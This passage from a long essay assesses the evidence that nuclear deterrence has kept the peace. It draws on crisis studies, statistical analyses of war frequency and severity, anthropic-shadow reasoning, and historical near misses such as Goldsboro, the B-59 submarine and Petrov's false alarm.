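| Attacks | 8 | 20 |
| Success rate in crises | 38% | 67% |
| Potential challengers who never attack | 92% | 80% |

The country with the weak reputation suffered two and a half times as many attacks as the firm country. Yet someone who studied only the crises would conclude that it was better at deterrence, because its threats worked in 67% of its crises, compared with 38% for the firm country. This selection effect arises because the firm country's reputation had already kept most of the opportunists out of the sample. In any one crisis, as Fearon stresses, a more believable threat would still have had a better chance of working, so firmness did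 not cause the failures.

Fearon illustrates this with two German crises. In 1903, Germany was using warships to press Venezuela to pay its debts, and German diplomats did not expect the United States to interfere. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean and hinted at war. The hints were not very credible, but Germany agreed to arbitration. In July 1914, Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, seems to have thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia, but he still supported Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. When Russia began to mobilise, the Germans believed the threat, but it did not deter them because they had already accepted the risk. He chose these cases to illustrate his theory, so they show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often.

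### The dispute over 58 crises

*What Makes Deterrence Work?*, a 1984 study by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, is the best-known attempt to count how often immediate deterrence works. It covers 54 crises between 1900 and 1980 in which one country threatened another and a third threatened to defend the victim. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the country it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. Fearon's theory makes this result less surprising for anyone who expects commitments to deter, because an alliance should already have discouraged the opportunists before a crisis began.

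A later version with 58 cases had 34 successes, or 59%. A case counted as a success if the challenger neither attacked nor obtained substantial concessions under the threat of force. The 1938 Munich crisis was therefore a failure, because Britain and France made Czechoslovakia give up territory, even though Germany did not have to fight for it.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of the same cases and rejected the great majority. According to Fearon, they accepted only ten as real attempts at extended immediate deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. The clearest success was an American warning to Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. But Huth and Russett pointed out that the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight, so even this case did not meet the definition the two teams shared.

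They agreed that deterrence succeeds only if the challenger was considering an attack and the defender's threat dissuaded it, but they disagreed about how to tell whether the challenger had been considering one. Lebow and Stein rejected a crisis over Morocco in 1911 because Germany "never seriously considered attacking France", and one over Turkey in 1947 because they saw no evidence that the Soviets were planning an attack. They thought Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 was probably a bluff. Counting cases like these as successes would mean crediting the defender with preventing attacks that were never going to happen.

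Huth and Russett had required signs, in official statements or actions, that leaders on the attacking side were at least considering force. In their reply, they accepted that intentions mattered but said that judging an attacker's seriousness would require explicit rules that did not depend on how the crisis ended. Lebow and Stein had not supplied any. This is a serious objection, because a historian who knows that no attack came may easily conclude that nobody intended one.

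Another invented example shows how much the two methods' results can differ. In 20 of 40 crises, the challenger is bluffing. In the other 20, it will attack unless a threat stops it, and threats succeed in ten of these. A researcher who looks only at outcomes counts the 20 bluffs along with the ten real successes, for a success rate of 75%. A stricter researcher requires documents that prove the challenger intended to attack. The ten attacks that happen are enough to prove intent, but a leader who gives up early may never sign an order, so suppose that such documents exist for only two of the ten real successes. The stricter researcher then counts two successes in 12 cases, or 17%. Both methods miss the true success rate, which is 50% among challengers who would have attacked.

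Fearon adds that "attack" may be the wrong alternative to consider, because a challenger would often rather bully its victim into concessions than suffer the losses of attacking. If the defender's threat kept those concessions small, it achieved something even if the challenger never planned a war. Danilovic (2001) responded to this kind of problem with a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 that counts compromise as an outcome between success and failure. This describes the cases better, but researchers still have to judge what the challenger would have gained without the threat.

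Fearon's selection effect may also explain part of the gap between 59% and 20%. Lebow and Stein required firm evidence that both sides meant what they said, so they kept the crises with the most determined challengers, where Fearon's theory predicts that threats will fail. The low success rate they found is therefore no reason to think that general deterrence rarely works.

### What the archives can show

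After the Cold War, Lebow and Stein had much better evidence about intentions. They used newly declassified documents and interviewed Soviet and American officials about the crises of 1962 and 1973.

On 24 October 1973, when Egypt and Israel were still fighting after a ceasefire, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might act alone and send troops to Egypt. The United States put its forces on alert worldwide, and no Soviet troops arrived. Soviet evidence indicates that Brezhnev had never intended to send them. Lebow and Stein conclude that the alert was irrelevant at best and that it needlessly angered him, because he had already ruled out intervention for fear of a war with the United States. If they are right, immediate deterrence did not cause his restraint, but general deterrence may explain much of it.

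They found a similar mixture in the Cuban missile crisis. American missiles in Turkey and American talk of nuclear superiority had made the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feel insecure, which helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy warned him against it only after he had decided, and the warning did not stop him. Yet once the crisis began, both leaders feared war enough to compromise. The United States could have used about 3,500 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union could have used at most 350 against the United States. Kennedy's advisers took little comfort from this advantage. One of them, McGeorge Bundy, said that if even one Soviet weapon had landed on an American target, "we would all be losers".

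Lebow and Stein therefore distinguish the reality of deterrence, the knowledge that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, from the strategy of deterrence, the use of threats and arms build-ups to influence an opponent. They argue that the reality restrained both sides, while the strategy helped cause the crisis. If this is right, the argument that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace gives little support to any particular build-up, because a modest arsenal might have frightened Khrushchev just as much and provoked him less.

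The archives can also expose false claims of success. President Truman said he had used a nuclear threat to force Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but researchers have found no record of the threat.

But even for the best-documented crises, the records do not show what sort of war the leaders feared. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled that the president worried mainly about a conventional war with the Soviet Union. Other advisers said they had nuclear war in mind and Kennedy probably did too. There is no evidence of which kind Khrushchev thought more likely. Lebow and Stein describe the fear in both crises as "strong but diffuse". The evidence therefore does not settle whether leaders feared any major war, as Mueller's argument requires, or nuclear war in particular, as Waltz's does.

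The same research led them to conclude that neither superpower was ever unhappy enough with the status quo to be tempted to go to war. This supports Mueller, though some of the evidence comes from the memories of former Soviet officials, who had reason to present their country as defensive. A more serious problem is that Soviet leaders formed their ambitions in a world where attacking the West could bring nuclear retaliation. If the archives contain no decision to conquer Western Europe, that may be because nobody wanted to, or because the risk of retaliation meant nobody thought it worth discussing.

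### Counting wars between nuclear states

Another approach compares countries that have nuclear weapons with countries that do not. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, used data on pairs of countries, with one observation per pair per year. He found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both countries have nuclear weapons, but that the chance of war is greater when only one does.

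In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) report that, by an earlier study's estimates, a pair of nuclear states was some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. They reproduced the study's results using its data and code, and traced this implausibly large number to a computational error. Using what they considered a more appropriate method, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons.

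The raw counts, which Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, takes from Rauchhaus's data, show why the answer depends so much on the method:

| | Observations with a war | Observations without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states have nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

A standard regression cannot produce a sensible estimate from the first row. Since no nuclear pair went to war, a bigger protective effect always fits the data slightly better than a smaller one, and the best estimate is infinitely large, a problem statisticians call separation. One common remedy adds half an observation to each of the four cells. The rate of war among nuclear pairs then becomes 0.5 in 806, about 4.5 times the rate among other pairs, so nuclear weapons appear to increase the risk of war even though no nuclear pair fought one. Beiser-McGrath recommends a different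 correction that avoids this reversal, although, like any correction, it cannot add information missing from the data.

The absence of war in the 805 observations is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war. Wars broke out or continued in 62 of the 454,814 other observations, or about one in 7,300. At that rate, 805 observations would produce 0.11 wars on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90%. If nuclear weapons made war impossible, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio therefore favours a perfect deterrent over a useless one by only 1.1 to 1.

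A defender of deterrence can fairly object that the average pair is a bad comparison, since most pairs are countries like Bolivia and Burma that would never fight. If nuclear pairs would otherwise have been 27 times as likely to fight as the average pair, the chance of a clean record would fall to about 5% and the ratio would rise to 20 to 1. But many nuclear pairs are allies, such as Britain and France, and others are far apart. In a London School of Economics blog post about their work, Bell and Miller (2013) give distance and the high cost of conventional war between great powers as other reasons for the peace. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, account for only about fifty of the 805 observations. The argument therefore depends on how likely those two were to fight without the bomb, which we can hardly estimate from the other 455,000 observations.

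One disputed case could also change the result. In 1999 India and Pakistan fought around Kargil, in Kashmir, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Some lists count this as a war. Adding it to the table as one war among 806 observations would make the rate for nuclear pairs about nine times that of the others, although that figure is weak evidence too.

### Smaller wars

Conflicts short of war are much more common and so should be easier to study. Many scholars expect nuclear weapons to make them more frequent, because two states may feel freer to fight on a small scale if they are confident that neither wants a nuclear war. This is called the stability-instability paradox. Rauchhaus found support for it, but Bell and Miller found little once they accounted for how often each pair of states had fought before acquiring the bomb. This correction matters because hostile neighbours may seek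 nuclear weapons because they keep fighting.

Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think studies of nuclear deterrence disagree because they leave out indirect conflict. When they include it, they find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This is consistent with nuclear weapons having pushed the superpowers' rivalry into other people's wars, but any two rivals with worldwide interests and enough money to arm their friends might fight indirectly even without nuclear weapons.

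Evidence from crises supports deterrence somewhat better. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and tried to correct for two selection effects. Opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. The weapons may therefore do more to limit confrontations than to prevent them. This differs from the usual view of general deterrence but fits Lebow and Stein's findings on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

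Results for nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones are less settled. Rauchhaus found more war between them. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict but no more war, and suggested that states expand their interests after acquiring the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, argues their finding relies heavily on modelling choices, including analysing every pair of countries in the world. Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed, attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. These attacks fit Rauchhaus's result, but two attacks on the same country cannot establish a general pattern.

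Better tests would start with countries that have a reason to fight. Huth and Russett (1993), in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals*, proposed following long-standing rivals and asking when one of them starts a military dispute. This approach includes the years without disputes, which a collection of crises leaves out. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compares nuclear states with one another. In his model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, presumably because any fighting could then set off a nuclear war. Mueller's theory gives no reason to expect that pattern, so evidence of it would help distinguish his explanation from nuclear deterrence.

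India and Pakistan are the closest thing to a test of the theory between neighbours with a serious grievance. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* states the usual prediction, that nuclear-armed states avoid even a major conventional war with each other. The two countries fought full-scale wars in 1965 and 1971, before either had tested a nuclear device. Since their 1998 tests, they have fought at Kargil and, in May 2025, exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Neither conflict became a full-scale war, which is consistent with the prediction, but Kargil counts against Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons make weak states especially cautious.

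The comparison is less persuasive because the full-scale wars stopped in 1971, long before the 1998 nuclear tests. Pakistan suffered a crushing defeat that year and lost its eastern half, which became Bangladesh. More than a decade then passed without another war before Pakistan could build a bomb. India's conventional superiority could explain that first quiet period, and it may have continued to restrain Pakistan afterwards. It doesn't explain as well why India, the stronger side, limited its response in 1999 and stopped after four days in 2025. Fear of a Pakistani nuclear strike is a plausible reason, but so are foreign pressure, the lives and money a longer war would have taken, and the lack of any aim that seemed to justify one.

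## How long must a peace last before it counts as evidence?

India and Pakistan have gone 55 years without a full-scale war, and the world has gone 81 years without a nuclear one. People often treat the length of such a peace as evidence in itself. Statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is, and for rare disasters it is weaker than most people expect.

### Zero events in 81 years

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The simplest way to estimate the yearly chance is to divide the number of uses since then by the number of years, but this gives zero, which is hardly believable. Surgeons have the same problem when no patient has yet died from an operation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut called the rule of three. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the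 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, if n is above 30.

The rule gives the highest yearly chance of war at which a clean record would not be surprising. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of n years without a war is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 81 years the limit is 3/81, or 3.7%. Teaching notes from the University of York use 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 4.5%.

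Below the limit, a wide range of rates fits the record comfortably:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Probability of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

Suppose someone claims that deterrence cut the yearly risk of war from 1% to 0.1%. That would be a large reduction, but the 81 years of peace are only 2.1 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

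It is a mistake to use the 3.7% upper limit as a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that choosing the upper limit to be cautious can backfire when people use it in further calculations. Trying to assume nothing does not help much either, because different ways of doing so give different estimates. If every yearly chance from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely in 1945, the average estimate after 81 quiet years is 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives 0.6%. The paper recommends using whatever else one knows, which for nuclear war means knowledge of arsenals, leaders and crises.

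The rule of three also assumes that the chance is the same every year. If it varied, 3.7% is roughly an upper limit on its average since 1945 and a poor guide to its level now. For example, if the chance was 0.1% in 80 of the years and 50% in the other, the probability of getting through all 81 was 46%, about the same as with a steady 1%. We cannot tell these two cases apart from the peace alone, though the danger next year could be ten times greater if the chance is a steady 1%. The early years may also no longer be relevant. Someone who thinks the end of the Cold War created a new situation has only the 35 years since 1991 to go on, and the limit rises to 8.6%.

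The other assumption is that the years are independent, and it fails if safe years come in long runs. Suppose half of all eras are completely safe and the other half carry a 10% chance of nuclear war each year. The average risk is then 5% a year. The rule of three would exclude that figure, because 81 independent years at 5% would all be quiet only 1.6% of the time. But an era picked at random has at least a 50% chance of staying quiet for 81 years, because half of all eras are safe. In that case, the long quiet would be excellent evidence that the present era is safe, but it would reveal almost nothing about the risk after this era ends.

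### Why the largest wars leave long gaps

Wars in general are common enough to count, since a new war between states has begun about every two years since the 1820s. Their history is hard to interpret because a few wars are thousands of times larger than most of the others.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, compares the sizes of wars to people's heights. If Americans' heights were distributed like the sizes of wars, with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, some 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of these people would pass long stretches of tiny ones and might conclude that no giants were left.

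Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that war sizes follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, Clauset puts α at 1.53. With that value, wars above a given size become only about 3.4 times rarer each time that size increases tenfold. Out of 100 wars with more than 10,000 deaths, about 30 would pass 100,000, nine would pass a million, and two or three would pass ten million.

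Escalation is one plausible reason for the heavy tail. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) describes a war by its deaths in the first year and the factor by which yearly deaths grow or shrink in each later year. Because the factors multiply, small differences between them soon produce large differences in deaths. A war that kills 10,000 people in its first year kills 150,000 in all if yearly deaths double for the next three years, but fewer than 19,000 if they halve each year instead.

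Long gaps between the very largest wars are normal. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least five million came on average 93 years apart. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%, so a peace of that length is not surprising.

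Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change in violence. This is more careful than their abstract, where they present the results as contradicting the long peace. Cirillo later went further in *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, where he wrote that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". They are in fact weak evidence of a decline, because a gap of sixty years is somewhat more probable if the rate has fallen than if it has not. Similarly, 81 years without nuclear war favour the lower rate by 2.1 to 1.

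Heavy tails also make past averages misleading, because the worst possible war has probably not happened yet. After correcting for this, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average death toll is at least one and a half times the historical average.

### Clauset's imaginary histories

The best-known test of the long peace is Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). It uses the Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Clauset called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter by size. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years.

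To test whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real ones. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a burst as violent as 1914 to 1939. Both the World Wars and the peace after them could therefore have happened without any change in the underlying risk.

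Clauset then extended the simulations into the future, assuming that large wars kept arriving at the slower post-war pace. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant, meaning fewer than 5% of the unchanging histories would look as peaceful. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He told Nautilus, in *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, that a richer model, with information on who fought and why, might shorten the wait somewhat.

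The 62% comes from a rather generous test, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who had a reason in advance to expect a change around 1945, such as the atomic bomb, would test that period alone. If the 24 large wars had been scattered at random over the 181 years, we would expect about 8.5 between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 10%. That is still not significant by the usual standard, but it makes the peace look much less ordinary.

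A statistically insignificant result is also not evidence that nothing changed. Five large wars in 64 years are five to six times as probable if the rate halved after 1939 as if it stayed the same. That ratio slightly overstates the case for a change, because the halving was chosen to fit the data. Clauset accepts in his chapter that any test is weak with so few large wars, and says that post-war efforts have not changed the statistics "enough to tell if they are working". But he was less cautious in University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), where he said that, statistically speaking, the efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war". His study could not establish that, because it could rule out a dramatic fall in the risk but would have missed a moderate one, which would save millions of lives over a century.

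### The case for a real decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the popular case for a decline in violence in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he argues that the modern state, commerce and cosmopolitanism have strengthened empathy, self-control and reason at the expense of revenge and sadism. Pinker knew about heavy tails, and in a passage that Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel quote in *After the Hemoclysm*, he calls a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

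His argument rests on the peace since 1945 and also on the declines he reports in many other kinds of violence. A record of peace needs this sort of outside evidence, but it is hard to know how much we can infer from a falling murder rate about the chance of a world war, since governments with peaceful citizens might still stumble into one.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thought the apparent decline was a statistical accident. His project *Trends in International Warfare* concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s. Like Clauset, he fitted power laws to the wars before and after the Second World War and could not reject the hypothesis that both periods had the same one. He saw no evidence that the way wars escalate had changed. If it had not, he wrote, a war deadlier than both World Wars was "not at all unlikely" within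 a reader's lifetime (quoted in Spagat 2023, *The Decline of Conventional War*). But his warning depends on the two periods being the same, and failing to find a difference between two small samples is weak evidence of that.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked at the same 95 wars and did find a change. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, rather than only the most extreme, and estimated that the distribution most likely shifted in 1950. Nygård told the university magazine Apollon that wars since Korea have killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

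An earlier version of the analysis, which Hjort described on a University of Oslo blog, shows more clearly how strong the evidence is. The median war before 1945 killed about 11,800 people in battle, and the median war afterwards about 5,300. Among the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, the clearest break came in February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. Hjort estimated α at 1.45 before that date and 1.93 after it. That change lowers the expected share of these wars that would be as deadly as the Second World War from about one in 33 to about one in 1,300.

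However, only 14 of the 51 wars came after the break, and none was anywhere near that size, so the one in 1,300 figure is a very long extrapolation. Hjort reported a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But he had first searched the data for the date with the clearest contrast, and testing at a date chosen that way tends to overstate the evidence for a change. His general test for any change was not significant, and a version designed to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06. Cunen told PRIO, in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, that the 1965 date was not "bomb-proof". Hjort told Apollon that the Korean War was the best guess for the break, but that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

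Later slides by Hjort at the University of Oslo extend the data to 2023, for a total of 97 wars. They show a significant change in the size that separates the largest quarter of wars from the rest (p = 0.022), but not in the median. The Norwegian work as a whole is moderate evidence that wars have become less deadly. Cunen's statement to Apollon that "we can already now say" the world is more peaceful is a bit stronger than this evidence supports.

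### What the two sides count

Some of the disagreement comes from the list of wars. Spagat and colleagues point out that the Correlates of War list of nineteenth-century interstate wars includes only those between belligerents that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and leaves out the American Civil War. These omissions make the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hide any later improvement.

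A different dataset, Project Mars, has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Before 1951, a new war began about 1.34 times a year. At that rate, about 82 wars would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below one in 10,000. For the larger half of wars, those with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the evidence of a decline is weaker but still fairly good, and the corresponding probability is about 3%.

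The decline is less clear among the deadliest wars. By low estimates, ten wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers between 1800 and 1950, and four did so between 1951 and 2011, which matches the 4.0 expected at the earlier rate. But seven of the ten took place in the first half of the twentieth century, and at that period's rate about eight would have been expected after 1950, so the decline reappears. With so few wars, whether the data show a decline depends on the starting date. Spagat and colleagues calculate that even for wars above the median size, which are much more frequent, their test would miss a 30% slowdown more than half the time.

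Dividing war deaths by world population affects the result as much as the choice of which list of wars to use. The decline is much clearer per head, because the world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that every person contributes equally to violence, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. On this view, population growth alone can produce an apparent decline. Spagat and colleagues reply that people use murder rates for good reason. India has more than twelve times as many murders as El Salvador, but a murder rate less than a sixteenth as high. The rate per head is the better guide to one person's risk of dying in battle, while the absolute number is better for judging whether governments have become less likely to fight an enormous war.

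Deaths in battle are an imperfect measure too. Better military medicine saves soldiers who would once have died, so wars may look smaller without being any less violent. But battle-death figures also leave out deaths from disease, which better medicine and hygiene have reduced. Disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War.

The two sides are also measuring different things. The Norwegians asked whether wars kill fewer people once they begin, Spagat and colleagues asked whether fewer wars begin, and Clauset asked whether large wars have become rarer. Wars could become less frequent without any change in how badly the worst ones escalate, and that is roughly the pattern in the data. The dispute continues in *Is the decline of war a delusion?*, for which Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues (2025) brought together 16 scholars. But only the largest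 wars bear on the claim that nuclear weapons or diplomacy prevented a third world war, and there have been too few of them to show whether the risk has fallen.

### Histories that nobody survives to record

Wars and plots leave survivors who can count them, but human extinction would not, so people will always look back on a history without extinction, however dangerous that history was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates of extinction risk based on past frequencies will therefore be systematically too low.

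Their example is a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, with a 10% chance that humanity survives an eruption. Imagine 1,000 such planets. After one period, 500 have had no eruption, 50 have had one that people survived, and 450 have had one that killed everyone. Of the 550 planets where people are still alive, one in eleven has an eruption in its geological record. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

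This arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it leaves out the evidence from our survival. If eruptions were that frequent and that deadly, hardly any planet would last long enough to have a long record, so our long record suggests that such eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this lowers the estimate by as much as the missing catastrophes raise it. The observed frequency in a long record is therefore a good guide to the true frequency.

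One can check this with a planet that has survived eleven periods with a single eruption, by comparing a 50% chance of eruption per period with a one in eleven chance. Among planets that survived, a record of exactly one eruption favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, the effect that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom describe. But surviving all eleven periods favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1, so the combined evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1.

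Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She and an Earthling know the same facts about the volcano, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only she could have observed a fatal eruption. Whether the evidence could easily have been different does not matter in itself. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from their survival, because he would have found centenarians whatever they ate. He would have learned a lot if he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100.

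The argument depends on treating humanity's survival as something people discover rather than take for granted, and Thomas expects some philosophers to resist the reasoning about self-location behind it. Someone who insists that survival is uninformative, because nobody could have observed anything else, can still believe in the anthropic shadow. But that person must also accept the implausible claim that four billion years of life on Earth are no evidence that the planet is reasonably safe.

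The dispute makes little difference for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. If nine in ten did, the recorded frequency would be only about a tenth too low, even by the reasoning in *Anthropic Shadow*. The 81 years are still weak evidence, simply because 81 years is a short record.

### From a change to its cause

Even if the Norwegians are right that war became less deadly around 1950, that does not explain why. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the year NATO was founded, and the Korean War began in 1950. Spagat and colleagues think both sides learned from it to keep their conflicts limited, after each had tried to take over the other half of Korea and failed, with terrible losses. Decolonisation and United Nations peacekeeping came in the following decades. The change could have come as early as 1945 or as late as the end of the Vietnam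 War, so we cannot use its date to choose between these explanations.

*Pi-Change* (2026), which tests a new method for finding such breaks, has the same limitation. It applied the method to deaths in wars of all kinds from 1816 to 2007, with 1914 and 1939 set in advance as likely turning points, and its results support a decline in the deadliness of large conflicts. But a better estimate of when wars changed would not show whether bombs, treaties or exhaustion changed them.

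Even if the worldwide rate of large wars has stayed the same, deterrence may have kept the superpowers from fighting each other. Clauset notes that wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia as Europe grew peaceful, so a real improvement in one region may not show up in the worldwide total. To test a proposed cause, researchers need to compare countries it affected with countries it did not. If wars declined just as much among states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally as among other states, nuclear weapons would be a poor explanation for the decline.

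## Do near misses show that safeguards worked or that luck held?

There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but several accidents and false alarms might have led to a nuclear explosion. Near misses like these are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a danger before it kills anyone.

Near misses in aviation have correctly predicted later accidents. American pilots send confidential accounts of close calls to a national reporting system, which Tamuz (2004) describes in *Understanding Accident Precursors*. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents with the same cause.

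Nuclear weapons are a much harder case. Andrew Bennett points out in a chapter of Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021) that researchers have been able to learn from near misses in aviation and anaesthesia because there are many to study. But *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists only 13 cases of near nuclear use, from 1962 to 2002. The list covers crises and false alarms but not accidents with the weapons themselves, one of which is the best documented nuclear near miss.

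### Two bombs in North Carolina

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Either could have exploded with about 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined the parts, and the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises their report.

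When the aircraft broke up, it pulled out safety pins that a crew member normally had to release, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to detonation. The first bomb landed almost intact by parachute and did not explode because a switch the crew controlled from the aircraft was still set to "safe".

The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. When it hit the ground, the shock turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also damaged electrical contacts that the bomb needed to detonate. The second bomb was not close to exploding, but it matters because it showed that a crash could move the kind of switch that had kept the first from detonating.

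Robert McNamara, who had just become defence secretary, later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion by "the failure of two wires to cross". That makes the escape sound more accidental than it was, since the switch on the first bomb worked as its designers intended. But switches of this type had failed in other incidents, so it was a bad safeguard to have to rely on. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) describes a memo reviewing the accident by Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, who thought one simple, vulnerable switch had prevented a catastrophe.

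### A submarine and a satellite

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was extremely hot, its equipment was breaking down, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the captain, Savitsky, wanted to fire. In Orlov's account, published in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky shouted that they would die but sink all the American ships. He then "was able to rein in his wrath", consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, and decided to surface.

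The popular version is more dramatic. When the story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*). Orlov's account gives Savitsky at least as much credit. Arkhipov himself, in his 1997 *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing and shining searchlights. He thought a captain might have taken this for an attack and dived. The National Security Archive says he avoided discussing his own part or the possible use of the torpedo, but it reads his talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have fired. The crew was clearly in danger, but the evidence for how close anyone came to firing rests on a few memories recorded decades later.

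The third case occurred on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. The new Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently set off the warning.

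Petrov later said he had been only about half sure of his answer, but a different one would not necessarily have started a war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have wanted more evidence than a satellite warning before launching. A wrong answer from Petrov would have removed one safeguard and left the others with only minutes to work.

| Near miss | What failed | What stopped it | Was that its purpose? |
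|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, first bomb | Safety pins and other devices that the break-up set off | The switch, still at "safe" | Yes |
| Goldsboro, second bomb | The switch, which turned to "armed" | A parachute that did not work and broken contacts | No |
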